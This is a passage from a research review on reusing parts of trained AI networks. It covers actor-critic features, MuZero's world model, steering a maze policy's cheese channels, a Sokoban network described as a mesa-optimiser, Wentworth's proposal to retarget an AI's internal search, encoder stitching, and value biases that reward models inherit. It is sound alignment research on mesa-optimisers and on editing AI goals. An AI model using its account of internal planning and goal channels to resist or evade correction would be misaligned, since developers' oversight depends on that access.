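Reconstruction kept everything and looks like the safest objective for reuse, but the test was easy because the representation had 128 numbers for an image of 144 pixels. A network that compresses a real camera image has to drop a lot, and when the objective counts every pixel equally, losing a small patch of dirt adds little to the error.

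### An actor and a critic with separate features

Two parts of a single agent can also have different objectives. The actor picks actions and the critic predicts future reward, but they often use the same features. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate features and measured what changed.

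Their measure was mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty that Pimentel and colleagues also used for probes. Suppose half of all rooms are dirty, and a unit in the robot is active in 90% of dirty rooms and 10% of clean ones. Knowing whether the unit is active reduces the uncertainty about whether a room is dirty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a unit that is active in every dirty room and no clean ones.

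The table shows how the information in each part's features differed from that in shared features, for agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, on Procgen, a set of 16 video games.

| Information about | Actor's own features | Critic's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
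| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part now up for inspection, and it either accepts or rejects that part. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. They define the ideal representation as the smallest one that still allows perfect performance. If a correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake earns 0, the ideal features are as follows:

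| Situation | Actor keeps | Critic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Good part, 5 parts left | accept | 5 |
| Defective part, 5 parts left | reject | 5 |
| Good part, 1 part left | accept | 1 |
| Defective part, 1 part left | reject | 1 |

The actor needs only two states, "accept" and "reject". These states don't encode how many parts remain or what is wrong with a defective one. They also don't help predict the next state, because whether the next part is good doesn't depend on the current one. The critic's state 5 is always followed by 4, so its consecutive states predict each other perfectly. But its states don't distinguish good parts from defective ones, because a perfect inspector gets the same reward from both. An agent acting only on the critic's features would do best to reject every part.

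Someone who wants to reuse part of this agent as a defect detector should therefore take it from the actor, and someone who wants an estimate of the remaining work should take it from the critic. In either case, the other part could do its own job perfectly and still lack the needed information. Real networks keep more information than their jobs require, so the difference between the actor and critic in the trained agents is one of degree.

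The rise in the actor's information about future reward does not fit this account, since the actor was not trained to represent that information. Garcin and colleagues attributed the rise to the data. The critic's predictions help determine how the actor's policy changes, and when the two had separate features, the agent visited situations that revealed more about future reward. The share of the available information that the actor's features captured did not change significantly. So an objective can change a network's features just by changing what the agent sees, even if the network gets no better at extracting information from it.

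Designers have a reason to separate the two parts anyway, because in these experiments agents with separate features outperformed agents that had shared features and four times as many parameters.

### The moves that MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero's world model has to predict rewards, values and moves, but not what the game will look like. The theory of value equivalence leaves open what the model learns in practice. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three tasks without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

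The study compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real game gave. The error was close to zero for one or a few steps of the agent's own play, but it grew with longer sequences. In a test of every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task), the model was less accurate on sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were often poor at judging the better policies the same agent learned later, at least in the pole and spacecraft tasks.

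A host that uses the model for its own plans is likely to try those unfamiliar sequences. He and colleagues simulated this by using a standard search algorithm to plan with the model, without guidance from MuZero's learned policy or value estimates. The search had some success at balancing the pole, but much less than when it used the game's true rules. It failed completely at the other two tasks.

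The inspector's makers would have the same trouble if they used the robot's model to predict what a kitchen would look like after a month without cleaning. The robot never leaves a kitchen dirty on purpose, so its model has had little chance to learn this. The tests by He and colleagues also favored the model, because they scored it only on the reward it had been trained to predict.

These errors may come mainly from the moves the agents avoided, as with the robot that stopped going under sofas, rather than from the objective, even though they look like omission. Separating the two causes would require training a second model on the same games with a different loss, such as one for reconstructing the screen. He and colleagues leave this for future work.

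### When reward teaches an agent to keep track

An objective may also require knowledge that training fails to produce. For example, a robot that moves between two rooms through one door, and can't see which room it is in, has to remember whether it has gone through the door an odd or even number of times to know where it is. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether reward alone teaches agents to keep track of this kind of information.

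The agents interacted with *finite automata*, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they receive symbols. In the simplest task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half the symbols, at random times, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the state, and gets a reward of 1 if the number of 1s is even at the end.

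The best possible agent always wins when it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, for an overall win rate of 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best possible score. Agents trained with a weak algorithm scored 0.66 on this scale, and a probe for the state did barely better than always guessing the most common state. Agents trained with PPO scored about 0.8, and the probe beat guessing by 13 to 20 percentage points. When Allchin trained the same kind of network with the states as labels, it learned them perfectly, so it had the capacity to represent them.

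Part of the difficulty may be that reward carries almost no information about early moves. In the counting task, a single later random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. Allchin expected similar trouble in *permutation automata*, where no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state, so the agent can never forget the past. On 153 new automata, the agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others.

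Most of these failures are unlikely to mislead a company looking for a source, because the agents also performed badly. Agents averaged at least 85% of the best possible score on 28 automata, and the probe recovered the state in 26 of them. High reward was therefore good evidence that an agent had learned what its task required. Low reward was weaker evidence that an agent lacked a good estimator, because the probe also recovered the state in 21 automata on which the agents played badly.

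Allchin also made the state easier to learn. On a harder counting task, the probe beat guessing by only 14 points when agents received an extra observation that was pure noise. When that observation revealed the state on 10% of steps, the margin rose to 38 points, and to 47 when the agents also had to predict it. Reward can therefore be a weak training signal even for facts that the reward depends on, and a small amount of direct evidence may help more.

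### Grammar ratings that depend on morals

The measurements so far could not have detected slant, because none of them shows which way errors lean. Probe accuracy and mutual information measure how much a representation reveals, and He and colleagues used the absolute size of MuZero's errors. A study of language models does measure the direction of errors.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of the grammar and morality of these 68 sentences were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The researchers then had language models rate the same sentences from −10 to +10.

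Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model, rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no mistakes. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Across all the sentences, the model's grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.45 with their moral ratings. Moral content influenced the model's grammar ratings, but bad grammar did not lower its moral ratings.

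The size of the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated grammar almost independently of morals. But when they judged the price of an object in the background of each scene, such as a watch or a clock, their ratings also rose with the morality of the action. GPT-5.4 Nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality and 0.61 with the real price.

In the open models, Cho and colleagues found a moral direction by subtracting the average representation of 48 sentences about bad actions from that of 48 sentences about good ones. They found a grammatical direction in the same way. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the two directions had a correlation of 0.75. A grammar checker built on that layer's grammatical direction would therefore give lower scores to well-written reports of crimes.

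They then intervened on the moral direction while the model was rating grammar. If *v* is that direction, with length 1, removing it from a representation *x* gives

*x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

This didn't work reliably even for changing moral ratings, so the researchers subtracted twice as much, which reverses the moral component instead of removing it. Doing this in the middle layers brought grammar ratings closer to people's. For prices, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. In the abstract of an earlier version, Cho and colleagues describe the confusion between grammar and morals as "repaired".

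It is odd that this repair works. Suppose the model's grammar rating is *g* + 0.4*m*, where *g* is the true quality of the grammar and *m* is the morality of the action. Reversing *m* completely would give *g* − 0.4*m*, which is just as wrong in the other direction. One possible explanation is that the model stores *m* in two places and the intervention reaches only one of them. The rating would then go from *g* + 0.2*m* + 0.2*m* to *g* + 0.2*m* − 0.2*m*, which is *g*. Cho and colleagues suggest that models may represent morality redundantly, but they did not test this. If they are right, the amount to subtract would depend on the model and the layer, and anyone reusing the features would have to calibrate it against known answers. The intervention also lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68.

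These errors clearly lean one way, but the training objective may not be the reason. Models trained only to predict text showed the same overlap between moral and grammatical directions as models further trained to follow instructions, so rewards for good behaviour can't be the only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap starts with ordinary language, in which "good" applies to deeds, sentences and objects, and that later training reinforces it. Separating the two causes would require comparing models trained on the same text with different rewards.

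### Choosing a source and a layer

When the host's task differs from the source's, the vision experiments suggest using features from before the last third of the network. These features are less processed, so the host needs more labelled examples or more training to turn them into an estimate. If the two tasks share their categories, the final layers may be better.

Broad training objectives seem to leave more to reuse. Training to recognise many kinds of object produced more widely shared features than training to remove noise, and training to reconstruct the input kept details that training on reward did not, at least in tiny images. For an agent, the company should ask whether the reward depended on the fact it wants to detect. A robot rewarded for removing floor dirt is a promising source for a floor-dirt detector if it cleans well, but a doubtful source for anything else. Adding a second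 objective may be easier than searching for another source, since Pendharkar's networks needed reward labels on only 5% of steps to recover a lost feature.

The evidence for omission is fairly strong, because Kornblith et al. and Pendharkar changed the objective while keeping the data and architecture the same. The corresponding experiment for slant is still missing. It would compare detectors from robots with reversed rewards for kitchens and attics.

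## Swapping perception and goals in trained agents

Engineers could leave the dirt detector in the robot and give the robot a new goal, instead of taking the detector out. If the robot pursued the new goal as skilfully as the old one, its knowledge of the room could not have depended much on the old goal. Researchers have tried versions of this on small agents, either by editing one network or by joining one agent's perception to another's decision-making. Some of these experiments changed the goal while keeping perception fixed. The others, which changed only what the agent perceived, are weaker evidence that perception and goals can be separated.

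### The proposal to retarget a search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes giving new goals to advanced AI systems in this way. Developers might train a capable system and find that it has the wrong goal. If they understood its internals well enough, they could replace the goal in three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
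2. Find the process inside the system that searches for good plans.
3. Rewire that process so that it searches for plans that achieve the chosen concept.

Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It would not help developers choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

One of the proposal's two assumptions is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes as the idea that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is false, the system may have no concept that matches what the developers want.

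The other is that training produces a general-purpose search, which accepts a goal as an input. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, compares this to a program that finds routes between any two points on a map. To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, the program might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search that generates subgoals like this already has to accept many goals, so it should accept a new overall goal too.

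### The world model as a separate part

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more directly about reuse. It predicts that an advanced AI's world model will be a separate module that stores concepts in a consistent format. One of its plans is to extract the world model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new policy on the world model. The new policy would not inherit any goals the old one had picked up. People could also consult the world model by itself, although it would stop improving once extracted.

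The main argument for a separate module is that any fact may matter for any plan. Suppose an AI plays chess against people and also argues with them. If these are separate activities, it can use two unconnected models of people. If it does both with the same person at the same time, a heated argument may distract the opponent from the game, and a lost game may change how the opponent argues. The AI then does better with a single model of the person, which its planner can use for both activities. According to the essay, there seems to be no similar reason for an AI's goals and habits to share a format, so they will probably be harder to read.

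The essay also acknowledges that language models do not seem to work this way. Researchers edited one model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, the model answered as if it stood in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it did not mention the tower. If the model kept its facts about Rome in a single store, the edit should have changed both answers. The essay suggests that researchers have not yet recognised the unified model, or that a unified model only becomes useful in more capable systems. Either could be true, but these explanations make the prediction hard to test, because finding scattered knowledge in any existing system would not refute it.

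Even a cleanly separate world model could lack information needed for a new goal. According to the essay, an AI trained to drive a car would probably discard information about planes in the sky, because no driving decision depends on them. A new policy trained on that world model could not learn to avoid planes, even if that were its goal.

### Shortcuts that serve one goal

The discussion under Wentworth's proposal produced two main objections. The first is that a useful search depends on shortcuts, which may work for only one goal. A system that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in coming up with good ones to compare. Replacing the goal used for the final comparison would not change how the system comes up with plans.

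One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible moves but also relies on estimates of which positions are likely to win and on tables of solved endgames. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the tables would be useless and the estimates would be misleading. The program's knowledge of how the pieces move would be unaffected, so the example is a better argument against reusing an agent's value function than against reusing its transition model.

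Wentworth replied that a system can have general methods for producing shortcuts. One such method is to solve an easier version of the problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes it easy to estimate the distance to the exit. The search algorithm A\* adds this estimate to the number of steps taken to reach each square, then explores the square with the lowest total first. A square that took 6 steps to reach and is an estimated 5 steps from the exit scores 11, so A\* explores it before one that took 4 steps and is an estimated 9 steps away, which scores 13. If the exit moves, A\* can recalculate the estimates using the same method.

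Another commenter asked why training would produce anything so general, since training that only ever rewards one goal should build in shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth answered that a search that calls itself on subproblems needs to stay general, and that developers would replace only the outermost goal. The commenter accepted that a system could work like this, but still expected real ones to be more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role. They also noted that someone could extract the search routine and use it elsewhere, but would have to supply new shortcuts by hand unless they also extracted the part that produces them.

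Wentworth largely agreed with the Stockfish commenter that most training tasks favour specialised methods, but argued that the resulting systems would not be generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent systems pose most of the risk. This is a reasonable defence of a proposal about future AI, but it comes close to conceding that the proposal may not work for someone who wants to reuse part of a specialised robot.

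The second objection is that trained systems may not search at all. Settling this requires evidence, and researchers have examined the internal computations of a few small agents.

### Cheese in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agents described earlier, also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

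Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent seeking only the shortest path, so being visibly near the cheese seems to attract the agent.

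About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To check this, they replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

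The contrast was weaker in a separate test, where the researchers averaged the effect over every square of 30 mazes. Replacing the 11 channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% on average when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. With 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

Changing a single number can redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues raised one value in one of the 11 channels to 5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a maze, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean:

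*P*path = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour.

Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activity from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went towards the top right, so editing the cheese channels did not remove its other learned goal.

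Mini and colleagues' edits mostly changed what the agent perceived, although they describe the edits as retargeting its goals. The agent still headed for cheese, but with false information about where the cheese was. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was moving. This made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, it behaved just as it did when they hid the cheese. A difference recorded in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had removed a desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

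This result may be more promising for reuse than a change of goal would have been. The channels look like a cheese detector whose output the rest of the network uses as a destination. Engineers could try using the detector's output for another purpose, or writing the position of something else into the same channels. However, the experiments measured how the channels affected the agent's moves, not how accurately they located cheese. The network had also learned from mazes with cheese in one small region, so the detector might be less accurate elsewhere.

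### New rewards for an old agent

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush set out to test Wentworth's idea on an agent with more varied tasks. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, with about 5 million weights. It played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Training rewarded it for increasingly difficult achievements.

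Bush first looked for a representation of the agent's current goal, using linear probes for several candidates. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained directly on the game's observations, without the agent. A player's surroundings and possessions often make the next goal obvious, so a probe could predict the goal from those alone. Pushing the agent's activity along the directions the probes had found also failed to make it pursue other goals.

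Changing the weights worked much better:

1. Train the agent further on a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, with a penalty for changing the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent, and leave the others as they were.

Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the fully retrained one. Agents altered this way hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

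In this experiment, the agent's goal changed while nearly everything else in the network stayed the same. Whatever the agent had learned about finding cows remained useful when cows became its only source of reward. But training penalised changes to the weights, so the small difference between the networks doesn't show that the original agent stored its goals in a few weights. The agent also received the game's state as symbols rather than as an image, so it didn't have to learn to recognise a cow. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a goal affects perception in a robot with a camera.

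The agent had also already learned to do most of the new goals on the way to its original achievements. Bush concludes that the new weights strengthen reflexes the agent already has, such as attacking a nearby cow. The results showed no sign of long-range planning that someone could redirect toward an arbitrary goal. The agent seemed to have different weights for different goals rather than one set of goal weights. This fits the second objection to Wentworth's proposal, though an agent that needed only reflexes for Craftax might be a poor guide to agents with harder tasks.

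### A planner inside a puzzle-solving network

One small network does appear to search when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In training, the network gained 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. Nobody gave it a world model or a planning procedure.

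Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network plays in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network keeps 96 grids of numbers in memory, each corresponding to the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing the path channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels' memory cut it by 10.5%, while erasing that of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

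The network builds its plan with small grids of weights called kernels, which spread activity from each square to its neighbours. Suppose a box is in column 3 of an empty row and the target is in column 6. The plan develops as follows:

1. The network detects the box and the target, and puts positive numbers in the "push right" channel in columns 3 and 5.
2. Kernels extend the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet in column 4.
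3. If there is a wall in the way, the network puts a negative number there. The same kernels spread it back along the path, which weakens the plan and lets another one develop.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues identify two familiar components in this process. The kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode where a box ends up when the player pushes it. The numbers in the path channels resemble a value function. They rise when a move leads towards a target and fall when it leads to an obstacle, and the network uses them to choose between moves.

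But the same kernels that encode how boxes move also spread information about whether a move is good. A number in a path channel represents both a planned move and how promising it is. Extracting only the transition model would require separating these two uses of the same weights.

The kernels can't extend a path until other parts of the network mark the boxes and targets, and they need those parts to mark the walls so that they stop. They also have a built-in preference for straight paths. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go on. A host that treated the strength of the activity as a prediction would predict too often that boxes travel straight. The underlying rule, that pushing a box right moves it one square right, is simple enough to write by hand without copying the preference.

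The value function would be misleading in a different way. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers in the path channels do not shrink as a path gets longer. The network usually takes the shorter path because the kernels extend all paths at the same rate, so the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. A host that took only the path values would get no information about the step penalty, because the network's preference for shorter paths depends on how the kernels run.

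Some parts of the network still work in new conditions. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 board after the researchers multiplied its kernels by 1.4. The original output layers couldn't handle a larger board, so the researchers replaced about 800,000 weights with a probe that has 135. The planner therefore doesn't depend on the output stage it trained with. However, the goal in these tests was still to push boxes onto targets.

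The network is evidence against the claim that trained agents never search. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and they found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random weights. But its search relies on kernels fitted to one game, which supports the first objection to retargeting. Marking an ordinary square as a target could presumably make the network plan a route there, but this would change what the network perceives, as in the maze. Making it *avoid* putting boxes on targets would require changing how the plans start and how they spread.

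### Joining one agent's eyes to another's hands

A more direct way to separate perception from goals is to split two agents with different goals and swap their halves. Each agent's *encoder* turns an image into a representation, and its *controller* turns that representation into actions. If one agent's encoder works with the other's controller, the encoder is useful for more than its original goal.

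Ordinary stitching trains a layer on the host's task. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, avoid this by having every agent describe what it sees in the same way:

1. Collect *anchors*, which are matching images from the different environments. For a racing game with green or red grass, the researchers replay the same driving commands on the same track in both colours, or change the colour of the images directly.
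2. Pass each new image and the anchors through the agent's encoder.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the new representation and each anchor's. It is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. Give the controller this list of similarities instead of the original representation, and train the agent this way from the start. Let the stored anchor representations change only gradually, so that the controller has a stable input.
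5. After training, connect any agent's encoder to any other agent's controller, without further training.

If *x* is the representation of an image and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are those of the anchors, the controller receives

*z* = [cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₙ)].

This helps when two encoders arrange images in the same pattern but in different directions. Suppose the first represents an image as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second encoder rotates everything by a quarter turn, so the image becomes (0, 1) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The representations differ, but *z* is (1, 0) in both cases.

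A drawback is that R3L can't use agents that someone has already trained in the normal way. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, remove this restriction with a method called SAPS:

1. Take two finished agents and collect matching images as before.
2. Pass each image through the encoder that trained on that kind of image, which gives pairs of representations *x*ᵤ and *x*ᵥ.
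3. Calculate the matrix *R* and vector *b* for which *Rx*ᵤ + *b* comes closest to *x*ᵥ.
4. Connect the first agent's encoder to the second agent's controller through this map.

Like the direct matching in the stitching experiments, fitting the map uses no reward or labels, so the map can't learn to drive by itself.

Both papers test agents on the racing game, in which an agent sees a track from above and earns points for progress. The table gives average scores for combined agents. The second column describes the controller's training, which used green grass unless red is listed. Intact agents scored between 829 and 872 on the standard task, depending on the grass colour and camera.

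| Encoder trained with | Controller trained for | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | Standard task, red grass | 167 | 787 | 786 |
| Red grass | Standard task | 157 | 810 | 859 |
| Blue grass | Standard task | 137 | 791 | 839 |
| Distant camera | Standard task | 152 | 527 | 714 |
| Red grass | Reordered commands | 138 | 790 | 838 |
| Red grass | No "do nothing" command | 252 | 817 | 853 |
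| Green grass | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 |
| Red grass | Slow driving | 83 | 476 | 824 |
| Blue grass | Slow driving | 95 | 564 | 746 |
| Distant camera | Slow driving | −49 | 303 | 762 |

Joining the halves directly mostly failed. Even when both halves came from agents trained with green grass and the same goal, the combined agent scored only 175. With R3L or SAPS, changing the grass colour reduced the combined agents' scores little or not at all.

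Most of these results do not concern goals. In the first four rows, both agents learned the standard task and only the appearance of the scene differed. The next two rows count as new tasks in the papers, but only the available commands or their order changed, and the car still earned points the same way. These two results show that a controller with different outputs can use the same encoder, which is a much weaker result than exchanging goals.

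### When the halves fail to work together

Combined agents sometimes failed even when the goal stayed the same. Ricciardi and colleagues also tested R3L on three Atari games with different background colours. Intact R3L agents won Pong by 20 or 21 points, while combined agents' average results ranged from a 7-point loss to an 8-point win. Combined agents also did much worse than intact ones at Boxing and, for most combinations, at Breakout. The researchers think these games require more precision than racing, where a driver can correct a small mistake on the next move.

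SAPS had similar trouble with LunarLander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft on a platform. The versions differed in background colour and gravity, but the aim was always a safe landing. Intact agents averaged 221 points with a white background. Combined agents scored much lower, though still higher than halves joined directly. Some combinations failed badly and pulled the average down, and the researchers suspect that small errors in the map caused crashes. They could not compare R3L because they had not managed to train agents on this game with it.

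A combined agent's failure doesn't by itself show that the encoder has kept its old goal. Errors in the connection between the two halves can also lower the score, just as they contribute to the stitching penalty. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare this agent with a combined agent whose halves had the same goal.

The slow-driving task is the only one in the table with a new reward. It removed the small penalty for each step and subtracted 100 points if the car's speed went above 35. Recombined R3L agents did poorly, with averages from 268 to 564. But intact R3L agents scored only 624 on this task, compared with 996 for ordinary agents, so exchanging the halves can't explain the whole failure.

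SAPS started from ordinary agents, and its average scores of 746 to 824 were 75% to 83% of the intact score. Ricciardi and colleagues call this comparable to the intact agents, which is generous. Scores also varied far more than on the other tasks, with standard deviations of 131 to 319 compared with 41 to 82, so some combinations probably drove well while others failed.

Still, this is encouraging evidence about omission. An affine map can't add information, so the standard encoder must have supplied most of what a slow driver needs. The evidence about carried preference is less clear, because a car loses points both when its encoder makes it go too fast and when it runs off the track, and we can't tell these apart from the total score.

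The two goals also overlap a lot, since fast and slow drivers both earn points by following the track and must detect where it goes. A harder test would use a controller trained on a task irrelevant to the first agent's goal, such as stopping beside particular patches of grass.

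## Preferences and biases that come along with reused parts

Researchers judged the recombined agents by how well they drove or landed, which would not reveal a host that does its job well but has picked up some of the source's preferences. Language models are better for studying such preferences because researchers can ask them what they prefer. In the experiments below, researchers reused a source's weights, the activity of a few of its parts, or only the text it wrote.

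### Reward models and the language models underneath

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers instead of writing them. They usually start from a finished language model because it can already process text. They train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, then use its scores to train a chatbot. The inspector's makers would do something similar if they took the robot's whole network, replaced the output that drives the wheels with a cleanliness score, and trained the result on labelled photographs.

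A reward model's scores are supposed to reflect the preferences of the people who marked the answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores also reflect the language model it was built from. They had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question, such as what the greatest thing ever is. In an earlier study, a reward model built from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built from Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

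The new study covered ten leading reward models and 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Christian and colleagues sorted the words using a psychology dictionary that lists words for *agency* (individual goals, such as "success") and *communion* (relationships, such as "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both families favoured communion, but to different degrees. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens for the Llama-based ones.

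The questions about the worst thing help control for how prominent a word is in a model. If a Gemma-based model ranked "friends" highly only because words about relationships are prominent in it, as cats became prominent in the image generator described earlier, it should also rank those words highly as the worst thing. But on those questions the order reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher. This suggests that the models value different things. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way on both kinds of question, so prominence could fully explain it.

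Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves, in the probabilities they gave to each word, both before and after training to follow instructions. They also compared the models using a piece of mathematics from chatbot training. Developers train a chatbot to earn a reward *r* while penalising it for moving away from the starting model π₁. The ideal result is a model π₂ that gives each answer *y* a probability

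π₂(*y*) ∝ π₁(*y*) exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where β sets the strength of the reward. Rearranging this gives

*r*(*y*) = (1/β) log(π₂(*y*) / π₁(*y*)) + constant.

Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody trained them that way. Junk tokens that neither model would produce dominate the raw ratio, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The weighted score is ½(0.1 + 0.5) × ln 5, or 0.48. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its weighted score is only 0.0000035.

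On this measure, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens that the smaller Gemma and Llama models share. "Love" scored second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Love" was in the bottom two in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap between the two words tended to grow with model size.

The best evidence that the bias comes from the reused weights is an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and training settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Using more data from a larger collection reduced it further, and they estimate that offsetting it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. But a reward model built from Qwen leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and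 its gap with Llama's persisted at the largest amount of data they tried. Another developer's pair of models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that developer's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text.

These preferences may persist partly because few comparisons in the training data bear on whether love is better than freedom. When the data don't settle a question, the reward model can keep the preference it started with. If this inference is right, adding data on the questions that matter would help more than adding data in general.

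I would count this result as slant. A reward model estimates what people prefer, and two models that learned from the same people gave estimates that leaned differently depending on the model family each came from. The training objective probably didn't cause the difference, since both families learned mainly by predicting text. Their training data may have differed in relevant ways, and so may many other details. Christian and colleagues expect the slant to become a carried preference in a chatbot, because a chatbot learns to write what scores highly, but they measured the scores and did not train chatbots on them.

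They also retrained the models with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap method that may preserve more of the source than full retraining. It freezes the original weights *W*₀ and learns only a correction, the product of two narrow matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here α sets the size of the correction, and *r* now stands for the *rank*, the width of the narrow matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

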